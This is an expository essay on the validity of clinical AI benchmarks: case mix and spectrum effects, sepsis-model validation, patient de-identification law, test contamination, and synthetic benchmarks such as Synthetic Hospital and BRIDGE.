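This reweighting works only if the groups capture whatever makes a case easy or hard. "Complex" might mean two illnesses in the benchmark and five in the hospital, in which case the 0.50 doesn't apply to the hospital. Differences in record-keeping cause the same problem. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, compared discharge summaries from two Taiwanese hospitals. At one, more than half of the summaries had all five of the sections that coders use most. At the other, the most common kind had only the diagnosis, the history and the course of treatment,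 with no section on operations or pathology. A model could therefore receive quite different amounts of information about two patients with the same illness, and reweighting by illness would not correct for this.

Each group also has to be large enough to estimate accuracy precisely. If a benchmark has 950 simple cases and 50 complex ones, Model A's overall accuracy of 0.88 has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Reweighted for the referral hospital, its accuracy is 0.62 with a margin of about 10 points, because the 50 complex cases now get most of the weight. If the benchmark had no complex cases, reweighting could not estimate the model's accuracy at that hospital.

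### Which patients reach the test

Suppose five other people come to the emergency department with chest pain on the same night as Mrs Novak. Three go home after a few hours: a man with reflux, a woman with a strained muscle, and an 84-year-old man with "chest pain, cause unclear" in his file. A woman with a massive heart attack goes straight to intensive care. The last patient arrives confused from a nursing home and is admitted, but nobody records a proper history.

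A researcher who uses only admitted patients excludes the three who went home. Two of them had nothing dangerous, so a model that flags a possible heart attack in everyone with chest pain will look better without them. Requiring a confirmed diagnosis for every case excludes the 84-year-old man, and requiring complete notes excludes the patient from the nursing home. Using an intensive care database leaves only the woman with the massive heart attack. If doctors then pick the cases they find interesting, they may leave out Mrs Novak because her case is too ordinary.

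The choice of hospital matters before any of these rules apply. Academic hospitals often get difficult cases by referral, and Alaa and colleagues took all their notes from one such hospital. Many other researchers use MIMIC, which also comes from a single hospital. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), which used the intensive care version, MIMIC-III, warns that its results may not apply to other institutions, other patients or current practice.

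Using records from more hospitals makes a result apply more widely only if the hospitals differ. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* tested seven models on 50 records from ten hospitals in seven Chinese provinces, but 48 of the records came from tertiary hospitals, which provide the most specialised care. Lung medicine, cardiology, gastroenterology and kidney medicine (grouped with urology) each supplied five cases. Equal numbers are useful for comparing specialties, but they don't reflect the mix of patients that hospitals see.

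In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from late 2025 on 539 inpatient records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Every patient needed laboratory results and at least one other test, such as an ECG or a scan. The researchers left out cases that were too simple, that lacked a history or examination, or that lacked an essential test, such as a brain scan for a suspected stroke. These rules are sensible for judging diagnoses fairly, but the results don't cover patients who lacked an essential scan. In a hospital with a queue for the scanner, those may be the patients whose doctors most want help.

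Specialists then reviewed 300 of the cases. They took 139 roughly at random, with some balancing across types of illness, and 161 because the models and the ward doctors disagreed most about them. Every model scored lower on the disputed cases, typically by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5.1 came first on both sets, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on the random cases and Gemini 3 Pro came second on the disputed ones.

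The scores of the ward doctors' diagnoses dropped more on the disputed cases than those of nine of the ten models. More than half of the 300 cases are disputed, so the overall averages probably exaggerate the models' lead over the doctors for the hospital's ordinary patients. The models were also ahead on the random cases, so their lead doesn't depend on the disputed ones.

Models in the same study can be scored on different cases. The two Claude models gave a diagnosis for only about 65% of the cases, mainly because they accepted at most 100 images at a time and some patients had hundreds. Bassett and colleagues averaged each model's scores over the cases it had answered, so the Claude models' averages come from a set with fewer large CT and MRI scans. Counting the missing answers as failures would have cut those averages by about a third. It would be fairer to compare diagnostic skill using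 only the cases that every model answered, and to report the missing answers separately.

### Spectrum effects

Researchers who study diagnostic tests have known about this problem since at least 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out that studies with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent how a test performs in practice. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives an invented example in which a family doctor finds two reports on a test for bacterial infection. In one, researchers compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the illness whom the test correctly clears) were both 97%. In the other, researchers tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a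 specificity of 92%.

If 10% of the doctor's patients with coughs and sore throats have a bacterial infection, a positive result is right 78% of the time based on the first report's figures and 50% of the time based on the second's. The doctor would prescribe antibiotics with much more confidence after reading the first report, although the test is the same.

The difference arises because many illnesses come in degrees and every test is sometimes wrong. An error is most likely to change the answer for a patient near the cutoff between ill and well. Mrs Novak's first troponin result of 19, above the limit of 14, could be the start of a heart attack or the effect of some other illness. A result of 2,000 would leave much less doubt. Almost any doctor or model will score well on a set of cases in which half the patients have results near 2,000 and half have results near 3.

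Requiring a confirmed diagnosis has a similar effect, because doctors are less likely to reach one for patients near the cutoff. The effect is even stronger in exam vignettes, because their findings are hand-picked.

The effects on real tests can be large. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for heart disease in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17 in patients with a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) of up to 140, but by only 3.8 in patients above that. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed that accuracy changed with how common the illness was. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each extra percentage point of prevalence. At that rate, moving a test from a clinic where 10% of patients have the illness to a hospital where 40% do would lower its specificity by 3 to 15 points.

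Many people call this "spectrum bias", but Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect". *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives a good reason for the new name. A result from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group, and the mistake is applying it to everyone else.

### What consumer benchmarks contain

Few developers publish enough about a benchmark's cases for anyone to reweight its scores. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) provides some of this information for six public benchmarks of health questions from consumers. It covers 18,707 questions, after excluding those that seemed to come from professionals. GPT-5.2 sorted most of these by topic, purpose, type of patient and the data they included, and simple rules sorted the rest. Two doctors who reviewed 80 questions found 97% of the labels reasonable.

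Only 5.2% of the benchmark questions included laboratory results, 3.8% included imaging reports, and 0.6% (110 questions) included text copied from a medical record. These benchmarks therefore offer very little evidence about how well a chatbot would explain a discharge summary that a patient pasted into it.

The topics also differed from those of a doctor's office. Managing a chronic illness was the purpose of 5.5% of the questions but the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Prevention accounted for 2.7% of questions and 23% of visits, while new symptoms accounted for about 24% of each. MedQA also contains proportionally more diagnosis and less treatment than hospital notes do.

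Office visits are only a rough target, because people may ask a chatbot about things they would never take to a doctor. The age figures are also uncertain, because the researchers could identify children (6.4% of the questions) and people over 65 (4.6%) only when a question gave some clue to age. Some of the other 89% may have come from older people who didn't mention their age.

The pooled percentages also depend on the size of each benchmark. 3,271 of the questions came from 857 synthetic cases about sleep and fitness data from wearable devices. Without those questions, the share with laboratory results would still be only about 6.4%. Almost all questions that combined several kinds of data came from one benchmark, MedRedQA, which collects posts from an online forum where doctors answer.

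Rajkomar and colleagues did not test any models, and they are clear that they found missing evidence, not worse performance. A model might be excellent at explaining discharge summaries, but no reweighting of these benchmarks could show it because they contain hardly any such cases.

### From one hospital to the next

Reweighting assumes that a model does equally well on the same kind of patient everywhere. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict from admission notes which patients would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge, and tested it at four hospitals in one New York health system. The model, with 109 million parameters, is much smaller than today's models and does not write text, so its scores don't show what today's models can do. But the researchers broke the results down in useful detail.

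On new patients from the second half of 2021, the model's AUROC was 0.746 at the first hospital, 0.730 at the second, 0.699 at the third and 0.512 at the fourth, barely better than guessing. The fourth hospital supplied only 3,451 of the roughly 162,000 training notes. Retraining the model on that hospital's notes alone raised its AUROC there to 0.572.

Case mix can't be the whole explanation. The model scored 0.709 at the fourth hospital on randomly chosen notes from the training years. Those notes could come from patients whose other notes the model had been trained on, while the later test used only new patients. A random split of one hospital's records can therefore make a model look ready for new patients when it isn't.

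AUROC varied as much between patient groups as it did between most of the hospitals. It was 0.808 for patients aged 18 to 35 and 0.648 for those over 60. It was 0.748 for patients with few other illnesses and 0.581 for those with the most. By race, it was 0.766 for Asian patients, 0.727 for white patients and 0.717 for Black patients. The lowest figure, 0.578 for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, is unreliable because the group was small. AUROC was also lower for patients with government insurance than for those with private insurance (0.652 against 0.764), but the government group includes Medicare, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over, so age may explain most of this difference.

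Unlike accuracy, AUROC can't simply be reweighted for a different mix of patients, because it compares pairs of patients, including pairs from different groups. Part of the model's overall AUROC probably comes from giving 80-year-olds a higher risk than 20-year-olds, which is correct on average but doesn't help on a ward where everyone is 80. A hospital with mostly elderly patients could therefore see a lower AUROC even if the model estimated each patient's risk just as well.

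### The sepsis alarm

Epic's sepsis warning tool, a prediction model that runs on the same records but isn't a language model, performed worse than expected in new hospitals. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUROC of 0.63 on nearly 40,000 stays at the university's own hospital. The tool raised an alarm for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

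Both the patients and the test had changed. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when clinicians acted. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores that came after clinicians had intervened. Some of the drop therefore comes from the stricter test, and the two AUROCs don't show how much.

A later comparison of nine hospitals is better evidence about case mix. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the tool did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggest that in very sick patients, sepsis is harder to tell apart from their other problems, which would be a spectrum effect.

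Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues found even worse results in two county emergency departments in Houston (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). The tool caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases within its six-hour window. They think this is partly because their patients, most of them Hispanic or Black, differed from those whose data Epic used to develop it. That is possible, but they didn't report accuracy by ethnicity, and their definition of sepsis also differed from Epic's.

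The second version of Epic's model does better, but its performance still varies between health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays in four American health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

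Wong and colleagues also checked results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied mostly with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no other major differences. A gap between ethnic groups can therefore reflect how ill the patients in each group are, so researchers should compare patients with similar illnesses before attributing the gap to the model.

Even the choice between counting stays and counting scores changes the case mix. The tool produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for weeks has far more scores than one who leaves the same evening. When the researchers counted each stay once, the AUROC was 0.90 at Emory and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. When they counted every score and asked whether sepsis followed at any time during the stay, the AUROC fell to 0.76 at Emory and 0.79 at Oregon, which reversed their order.

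### Do language models keep their order?

There is less evidence on whether a new setting changes the ranking of language models. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model that sorts patients' online messages by what the patient wants. Its developers trained it on messages to one hospital, then tested it on 497 messages from a nationwide Chinese platform with more first-time enquiries. Its F1, a score that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell from 0.680 to 0.582. The scores of two small language models without this training, Qwen2.5-7B and HuatuoGPT-II, fell by about 0.20, to 0.39. The ranking of the three models stayed the same, but the trained model's lead over HuatuoGPT-II grew from 0.085 to about 0.19.

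*AIPatient Arena* (2026), which tests models in simulated consultations based on records, also found that the ranking of models stayed largely stable across three datasets. This is encouraging, though two of the datasets are structured much like published case reports. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so agreement between those two datasets is little evidence that the ranking would hold for ordinary clinic patients.

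Scores for different languages are hard to compare for a similar reason. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) tested models on extracting facts from reports on soft-tissue tumours. The models averaged 0.76 in English and 0.70 in Dutch, but agreement among the people who labelled the reports was also lower in Dutch (0.68) than in English (0.73). The Dutch reports may have been harder for both people and models to interpret.

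### What a report should state

Messick argued that validity belongs to the conclusion drawn from a test rather than to the test itself, so the same benchmark result can support a valid conclusion about one hospital but not about another. The result from the benchmark with 80% simple cases justifies choosing Model A for a clinic with similar patients, but not for the referral hospital.

Improving a model for one place can make it slightly worse for another. *Early recognition of sepsis-associated acute kidney injury* added records from a local hospital in China to the MIMIC records used for training. The model then did slightly worse on MIMIC patients and clearly better at the local hospital, so a benchmark built only from MIMIC would have shown only the decline.

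A hospital's safest check is to test the models on its own patients. With 200 consecutive cases, it could estimate an accuracy of 0.7 to within about 6 percentage points, which is enough to notice a fall like Model A's, from 0.82 to 0.62.

Most readers of a benchmark can't do this, so they depend on what its makers report. Usher-Smith and colleagues point to STARD, a reporting standard for studies of diagnostic tests, under which researchers should describe their patients in detail, including how severe their illnesses were. They also want researchers to report results for each centre and subgroup. Rajkomar and colleagues propose that every health benchmark have a profile covering its topics, the purposes of its questions, how much context the questions give, how complex and urgent they are, and what data they include. They model the profile on the rules for reporting clinical trials, which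 require researchers to say who took part but not to prove that the people they left out would have done worse.

For a benchmark made from records, the report should also name the hospitals, the dates and the departments, and give the number of cases that each selection rule removed. It should say how many cases each model left unanswered. Most usefully, it should give the number of cases and each model's accuracy for every major group. The referral hospital could have avoided buying the wrong model if it had seen the accuracies of Models A and B separately for simple and complex cases.

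## How can records be used without exposing patients or the test?

The referral hospital would learn even more from reading a benchmark's cases, but it usually can't. Publishing patients' notes could reveal who the patients are. It could also spoil the test, because developers may train their next models on anything they find online. Most ways of preventing these problems also make results harder for outsiders to check.

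### What US law requires

A US hospital can release patient records freely once it has de-identified them under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. HHS, the federal health department, explains the two permitted methods in its guidance.

Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, full-face photographs and most places smaller than a state. This applies to details about the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household. The hospital may keep only the year of a date, and ages over 89 become "90 or older". It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone. Under the alternative, expert determination, a qualified person judges that the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis. This can let the hospital keep useful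 details such as full dates.

If records kept only the year of each event, a researcher testing a model couldn't tell whether Mrs Novak came back 18 days or six months after discharge. MIMIC, the Boston hospital collection, therefore moves each patient's dates to a fictional period but preserves the intervals between them.

HHS says properly de-identified data still carries a very small risk of identification. But the HIPAA Privacy Rule no longer restricts the data, and a hospital doesn't have to have recipients sign an agreement.

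### Why notes are hard to clean

Identifying details are harder to find in notes than in billing tables, where column headings usually show which entries are names or dates. In an example from HHS guidance, "5/97" in a note could be a date or a ratio. The guidance lets a hospital keep an unexplained "Newark, NJ", which might be the patient's address or the scene of a car accident, but the hospital must remove a remark that the patient is executive vice president of the state university. Even a note without names can identify someone, such as a woman whose unusually large multiple birth was in the news.

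Software that finds most identifiers in some notes can miss most of them in others. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model that was trained on one set of annotated notes and found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from another source, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. A tool that finds 97% of names would still miss 300 out of 10,000.

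The true miss rate may be higher than the measured one. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports identifiers that the software missed and that were also absent from the answer keys used to test it. As with a wrong diagnosis label, an error in the answer key distorts the score, because a tool isn't penalized for missing a name that the annotators also missed.

A missed name doesn't necessarily expose a patient, because it may be a common surname or belong to a nurse. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) cites an audit that found no identifiers left in the 17 categories other than dates. The auditors estimated that shifted dates left fewer than 0.025% of patients at risk, or fewer than 25 in a release of 100,000. Results vary so much that a hospital should check a sample of its own notes by hand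 before relying on a tool's published accuracy.

Removing too much information from records also damages the test. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) notes that deleting every passage that might identify a patient also deletes clinical content. MedDeID's developers give the example of a two-month-old baby whose age becomes "0 years old", which hides the age in months that a paediatrician needs. Replacing identifiers with realistic fake ones does less damage, and it makes any real name left in by mistake harder to spot.

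### The European Health Data Space

European Union law generally forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, such as consent or scientific research. A new regulation, the European Health Data Space, will give researchers a common way to access records. The European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* says the regulation's rules on research and other secondary uses will apply to most kinds of data, including EHRs, from March 2029. According to A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems*, the permitted purposes include testing and evaluating AI systems.

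Under the European Union's regulation, researchers will need a permit from a national health data access body. They will work in a secure computing environment, where they may see pseudonymised records (with codes in place of names) only if anonymised data isn't enough. They may take out only non-personal data, such as statistics, and must not try to identify patients. US hospitals can give researchers copies of de-identified records, but European researchers will mostly have to analyse records inside the secure environment.

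Patient opt-outs make results harder to reproduce. The access body must delete the records from the environment within six months of the permit's expiry. It may keep the formula for assembling them, so another team could rebuild the dataset under a new permit, but some patients may have opted out by then. Opt-outs can also change the case mix. If people with psychiatric illnesses opt out more often than others, a benchmark will contain too few of them.

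### Sending records to a commercial model

MIMIC is de-identified, but researchers still have to apply for access. They must take a course on research with human subjects, get approval from PhysioNet, which distributes the data, and sign a data use agreement. PhysioNet's licence allows only scientific research, and users must report anything that might identify a person.

The agreement also forbids giving third parties access, which is a problem when the model runs on a company's servers. PhysioNet, which distributes the data, told researchers in *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) not to send the data to ChatGPT or through OpenAI's API. It suggested using Microsoft's Azure version of the GPT models with human review switched off. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) no longer recommends any service and strongly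 recommends running models locally. Researchers who use a cloud service must check that the provider doesn't keep the data, train on it or let anyone read it, and they shouldn't use the service if they can't fully verify this.

Few researchers can inspect a company's servers, so a cautious team will test only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some teams test commercial models on MIMIC, and GPT-5.2 came first on EHRBench. Leaving out commercial models narrows the range of ability compared and excludes models that hospitals are likely to buy.

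Hospitals can run large models themselves. Yuksel (2025) describes an assistant that ran on a European university hospital's own computers and was based on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters. Over five months, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with it. The study covers how staff used the assistant, not how accurate it was, but hospitals could use a similar installation to test models on old cases.

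### When the test gets into the training data

Contamination means that test items are in a model's training data. It can happen when developers collect text from the web, or when a company keeps the questions that researchers send to its model. Researchers can look for it in several ways, but none is conclusive.

Researchers can search the training text for long passages from the test. One such search detected nearly all of MedQA's questions in an open collection. This method requires access to the training data, which most developers keep secret, and it can miss translations and paraphrases.

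Evaluators can also give the model the first half of an item and ask it to continue. If the model reproduces a long, unusual passage word for word, it has almost certainly seen the item. If it doesn't, it may still remember the answer.

Another method is to change an item's key findings, such as Mrs Novak's troponin results. A model that keeps its old answer may be recalling the original question or just giving the usual exam answer. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) cites a study in which models scored 64% on multiple-choice questions about an organ that doesn't exist. The models can't have learned facts about the organ, so clues in the questions can produce a high score without any contamination.

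The most useful check is to compare the model's scores on public items and on new ones it can't have seen. Suppose a model gets 92% of a benchmark's public cases right but only 84% of its private ones. The private cases may just be harder, which can be tested with an older model trained before the public cases appeared. Suppose that model gets 80% of the public cases right and 78% of the private ones. If the private cases are about 2 points harder for both models, memorization may explain about 6 points of the newer model's 8-point gap.

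A private test set is useful only while it stays private. Fourteen of MedHELM's datasets are private, and NOHARM, a benchmark made from rewritten clinical cases, has both a public and a private set. But testing a model means giving it the private cases, and if it runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the questions, though not the answers.

Even scores leak information about the private cases. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score on 268 private cases has a standard error of 2.8 points. A developer who submits 20 equally good versions with independent errors and reports the best score can expect about 75%. Owners should therefore limit the number of submissions and publish every score.

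### What each arrangement protects

The table compares six ways of using records.

| Arrangement | What it protects | Main cost | Who can check the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gated release, as with MIMIC | Patients, through de-identification and a signed agreement | Commercial models are hard to test; cases may still enter training data | Any approved researcher |
| Models run inside the hospital | Patients and the test | Computers and staff; developers must hand over the model | Hospital staff and invited auditors |
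| Private test set scored by its owner | The test, and patients if the model runs locally | Outsiders can't see wrong labels | The owner |
| Federated evaluation | Patients and the test, at several hospitals | All sites must prepare their data in the same way | Each hospital, for its own part |
| Rewritten cases | Patients, if the rewriting is thorough | Clinicians' time; the cases may become tidier | Anyone, if published, except against the original record |
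| Fully synthetic records | Patients, if no real records went into them | Someone must show that they are realistic enough | Anyone, if published |

In federated evaluation, each hospital runs the same model and scoring program on its own data and returns only the results. MedPerf, an open platform from the engineering consortium MLCommons, works this way. This works well for open-weight models, but developers of commercial models rarely give out copies to run.

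A clinician who rewrites a case already knows the diagnosis and, like someone writing a discharge summary, may leave out details that suggest other diagnoses. This makes the case more like an exam question, so agreement between scores on rewritten cases and scores on MedQA would be weaker evidence that MedQA reflects performance on real records.

According to PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), anyone sharing a dataset or model made from MIMIC, a gated collection, should do so on PhysioNet under the original agreement. This applies to benchmarks built from MIMIC, so researchers can't simply post them on the open web.

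### Hospitals as validators

Alaa and colleagues propose that each hospital compare public benchmarks with its own cases, without sharing its records, and publish only the validation scores. Leaderboards would rank the benchmarks by these scores, and developers could choose those that did well at hospitals like the ones they want to sell to.

Alaa and colleagues don't specify what a validation score should contain. Their MedQA experiment suggests including α, a rank correlation, and a measure of how well the benchmark covers the hospital's work. But α means little without β, so each hospital would do better to publish four counts per model, from which readers can calculate both. Here is an invented example with 400 exam questions and ten matching patients per question.

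| | Right about the patient | Wrong about the patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right on the exam question | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Wrong on the exam question | 250 | 750 |

Anyone can calculate from these counts that the model got 75% of the exam questions and 51% of the patients right. α is 1,800 out of 3,000, or 0.60, and β is 250 out of 1,000, or 0.25. The hospital should report missing answers separately and state how many questions the counts are based on.

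Hospitals would also have to agree on several things before they start:

- which models to test, in which versions and with which prompts
- how to match patients to questions, and when to cut off the record
- where the labels come from, and how many of them specialists have checked
- which patient groups to report separately.

Reporting results by group creates a new privacy problem. If only three patients at a hospital have a rare disease, a table of results for that group might identify them. Hospitals could withhold small counts, but evidence is often scarcest for rare groups. A trusted intermediary could combine the counts from 20 hospitals with six such patients each and publish one result for all 120.

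Outsiders would still have to trust each hospital's work. Hospitals could reduce the need for this trust by publishing their code and letting independent specialists review some of the labels on site. They could also run their code on the same public set of synthetic patients. If two hospitals then got different scores for the same model, the difference would have to come from their software, their settings, or chance variation in the model's answers.

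A leaderboard of benchmarks could mislead if it counts endorsements, because a benchmark approved by ten similar academic hospitals would rank above one that has held up in three very different settings. It also needs to include failures, because a hospital that finds no relation between a benchmark and its own cases has an important result but might see little reason to publish it.

European law will offer a route similar to this proposal. Under the EHDS, anyone with a permitted purpose can ask an access body for anonymised statistics without seeing the records. The body has three months to assess the request and should, where possible, answer within another three. A hospital can also become a "trusted health data holder", which assesses applications for its own data and provides the secure environment, though the access body makes the final decision. It isn't clear whether access bodies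 would run 30 language models to answer a request for statistics.

### Synthetic Hospital

Park and colleagues use only invented patients in their benchmark. It has 1,268 of them, with 5,602 visits in total, all created from published study material for medical exams.

The process began with 7,003 USMLE-style questions. A language model, Kimi 2.5, listed the diagnoses and findings in each question and rated each finding's importance. Software linked these to standard medical codes. A program then grouped questions that could describe the same person at different times. The patients in a group had to have the same sex, similar ages and no contradictory smoking or drinking habits, and each added question had to share a diagnosis with another in the group. Finally, Kimi gave each patient a background, put the visits in order and edited the later histories to mention earlier visits.

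One patient, a 58-year-old man with diabetes, is assembled from three questions. He comes in with a perforated appendix and septic shock, has a crisis of very high blood sugar eight months later, and goes into respiratory failure eight months after that. Even this example shows the method's weakness. Kimi's background for the man includes an earlier operation to remove his appendix, so the reference answer for his first scan lists "stump appendicitis", a rare infection of the part of the appendix left after such an operation, but the diagnosis in the original question is ordinary appendicitis.

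The labels for the diagnosis task are the correct answers to the original exam questions. This is an advantage over hospital records, where labels depend on what a busy doctor wrote down. The labels for the summary task are less independent because they rely on Kimi's ratings of which findings matter.

Park and colleagues asked ten physicians to distinguish five synthetic records from five real MIMIC records. The physicians were right in 53 of 100 judgements (95% confidence interval 43 to 63%), about what guessing would give. But the researchers had first converted the real records to the synthetic format and removed the sections that only one kind of record could contain. If physicians could spot the difference 60% of the time, a test of this size would fail to detect it more often than not. The test also covered only five of the 1,268 patients.

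Another check tested the links between diagnoses that are used to decide which findings matter to a specialist. A physician listed 119 links that the benchmark should contain, such as the one between diabetes and kidney disease. The benchmark contained 111 of them (93%), but the team had added 15 of those by hand, so the automatic method found 96 (81%). The researchers haven't yet measured how many of the benchmark's links are wrong.

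They then tested ten models on 200 patients. This table shows some of the results for listing a patient's diagnoses and for summarising the record. Both scores are versions of F1, which goes up to 1.

| | Diagnoses | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi 2.5 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| GPT 5.3 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Average of seven physicians, on 13 patients | 0.66 | 0.05 |

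The physicians' score of 0.05 for summaries is probably misleading. The scoring gives credit for each item on a list of up to 20 key findings, and physicians probably write short summaries that leave most of them out. The score is much more likely to measure completeness than to show that Gemma 3 summarises records seven times better than a doctor.

The diagnosis task has label leakage. Each note's past medical history begins with a list of the correct diagnoses from all earlier visits. Park and colleagues describe hiding the assessment and plan from the models, but not this list. Across the whole benchmark, 4,334 of the 5,602 visits (77%) are followed by another, so most of the answers appear in a later note. A model could use the useful skill of finding them there without diagnosing the patient.

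This may also help explain why a ranking reversed when models received the records differently. When Park and colleagues gave three models the relevant records directly, Llama 4 Scout came last at diagnosis, with 0.55 against 0.71 for GPT 5.3. When the models had to search the record themselves, Scout came first, with 0.89 against 0.84. Scout may have been good at finding the list.

Because Kimi wrote the records and also came first at diagnosis, the researchers had GPT 5.3 rewrite the notes of 100 patients and compared four models on both versions. Kimi kept its advantage. The models' rankings on the two versions correlated at 0.8 on three tasks, meaning that one neighbouring pair swapped places in each, and at −0.4 on finding evidence in the record. But the labels stayed the same, so the comparison doesn't test whether Kimi benefits from having rated the findings.

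Contamination also remains possible because the original exam questions come from public study material, where models may have seen them with their answers. The benchmark does prevent developers from training directly on the private answers. Only the owners' scoring program can use the labels for the private set of 268 patients, and no exam question appears in more than one set.

### Can synthetic records validate a benchmark?

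Park and colleagues present Synthetic Hospital as a benchmark, not as a check on MedQA. It would be a poor check because both consist of material in the style of the same exam, so if they ranked models alike, shared questions or style could be the reason. They also acknowledge that their records don't deliberately include gaps, contradictions or documentation errors. These problems are among the main reasons to doubt that exam scores carry over to real records.

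Making the records more realistic would help, but looking real to a doctor isn't enough. What matters is whether models that do well on the synthetic patients also do well on real ones. Even a strong correlation there leaves a lot of room for error. If a benchmark's correlation with synthetic cases is r₁, and the synthetic cases' correlation with real ones is r₂, the benchmark's correlation with real cases can lie anywhere in the range

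r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

When both correlations are 0.8, the range is 0.28 to 1, so the benchmark could be an excellent or a weak guide to performance on real patients. When both are 0.95, the range is about 0.81 to 1, which would be good enough for many purposes.

Measuring r₂ requires real records, so at least a few hospitals would have to run the same models on both real and synthetic patients. Those hospitals could check the benchmark directly and would hardly need the synthetic patients. Everyone else would benefit from them, provided that r₂ was not much lower at hospitals with different patients.

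Synthetic records are already useful for narrower questions. A researcher can change one troponin result, or add ten pages of irrelevant notes, and know the right answer. If a model with a near-perfect exam score fails such a test, it has a weakness that the exam did not detect, even if the record as a whole is not realistic.

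## What does a lower score on clinical text show?

Researchers who build benchmarks from real clinical text usually find that models score far lower on them than on licensing exams. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager et al., Nature Medicine, 2024) reported this finding, and two large later benchmarks, BRIDGE and MedHELM, both cite it. The drop in score shows how much ability a model loses when it gets a real record in place of an exam question only if both scores are on the same scale, and they rarely are.

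### Two numbers from BRIDGE

BRIDGE has 87 tasks in nine languages. Its developers, many of them at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Boston, tested 95 models and published the results in Nature Biomedical Engineering in 2026. According to Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, the best model scored as high as 92 on medical exams but 44.8% on BRIDGE. Medical Economics (2026) repeated both figures and called the gap a "large performance delta".

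The figures come from two different models. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the paper, reports the 92 for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 44.2 on BRIDGE. The 44.8 is Gemini 2.5 Flash's score. Mistakenly combining the two models' figures hardly changes the gap, since the confidence intervals of their BRIDGE scores overlap. The bigger problem is comparing 44.8, which isn't a percentage, with the percentage of exam questions answered correctly.

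Wu and colleagues' October 2025 revision of the preprint covers 95 models, as does the published paper. Of the 87 tasks, 68 use notes from health records or clinical case reports, and 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. BRIDGE's sources include the MIMIC collections of patient records, so Bedi, Cui and colleagues, who made MedHELM, are wrong to write that it "does not use real-world patient records". But "clinical text" is a broad category here, and a published case report is usually much tidier than a ward note.

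The tasks also ask for very different things, and BRIDGE scores them in three ways.

| What the model has to do | Example | Main score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a label | Predict from a patient's notes whether the patient will die in hospital | Accuracy |
| Extract or code details | Find every drug in a note, with its dose | F1 |
| Write text | Summarise a hospital stay | ROUGE, a measure of shared wording |

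The overall score is the unweighted average of the main scores on all 87 tasks, many of which involve extraction or coding. Listing the drugs in a note is useful, but a model's failure to list them in the expected form is weak evidence that it could not have made the diagnosis.

### What 44.8 is an average of

Even accuracy means different things on different tasks. Guessing is right far more often on a yes-or-no task than on one where the model has to choose among hundreds of billing codes. Averaging accuracy across such tasks gives a number with no clear chance level to compare it to.

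F1 on the extraction tasks counts an item as correct only if the model both finds it and describes it correctly. Suppose a note about Mrs Novak mentions four conditions, and the model finds all four but gives the wrong status for two. It scores 50. Marking a clot in the lungs as present when the doctors had ruled it out is a serious medical error, and writing "past" where the annotation rules required "resolved" is not, but both lower the score by the same amount.

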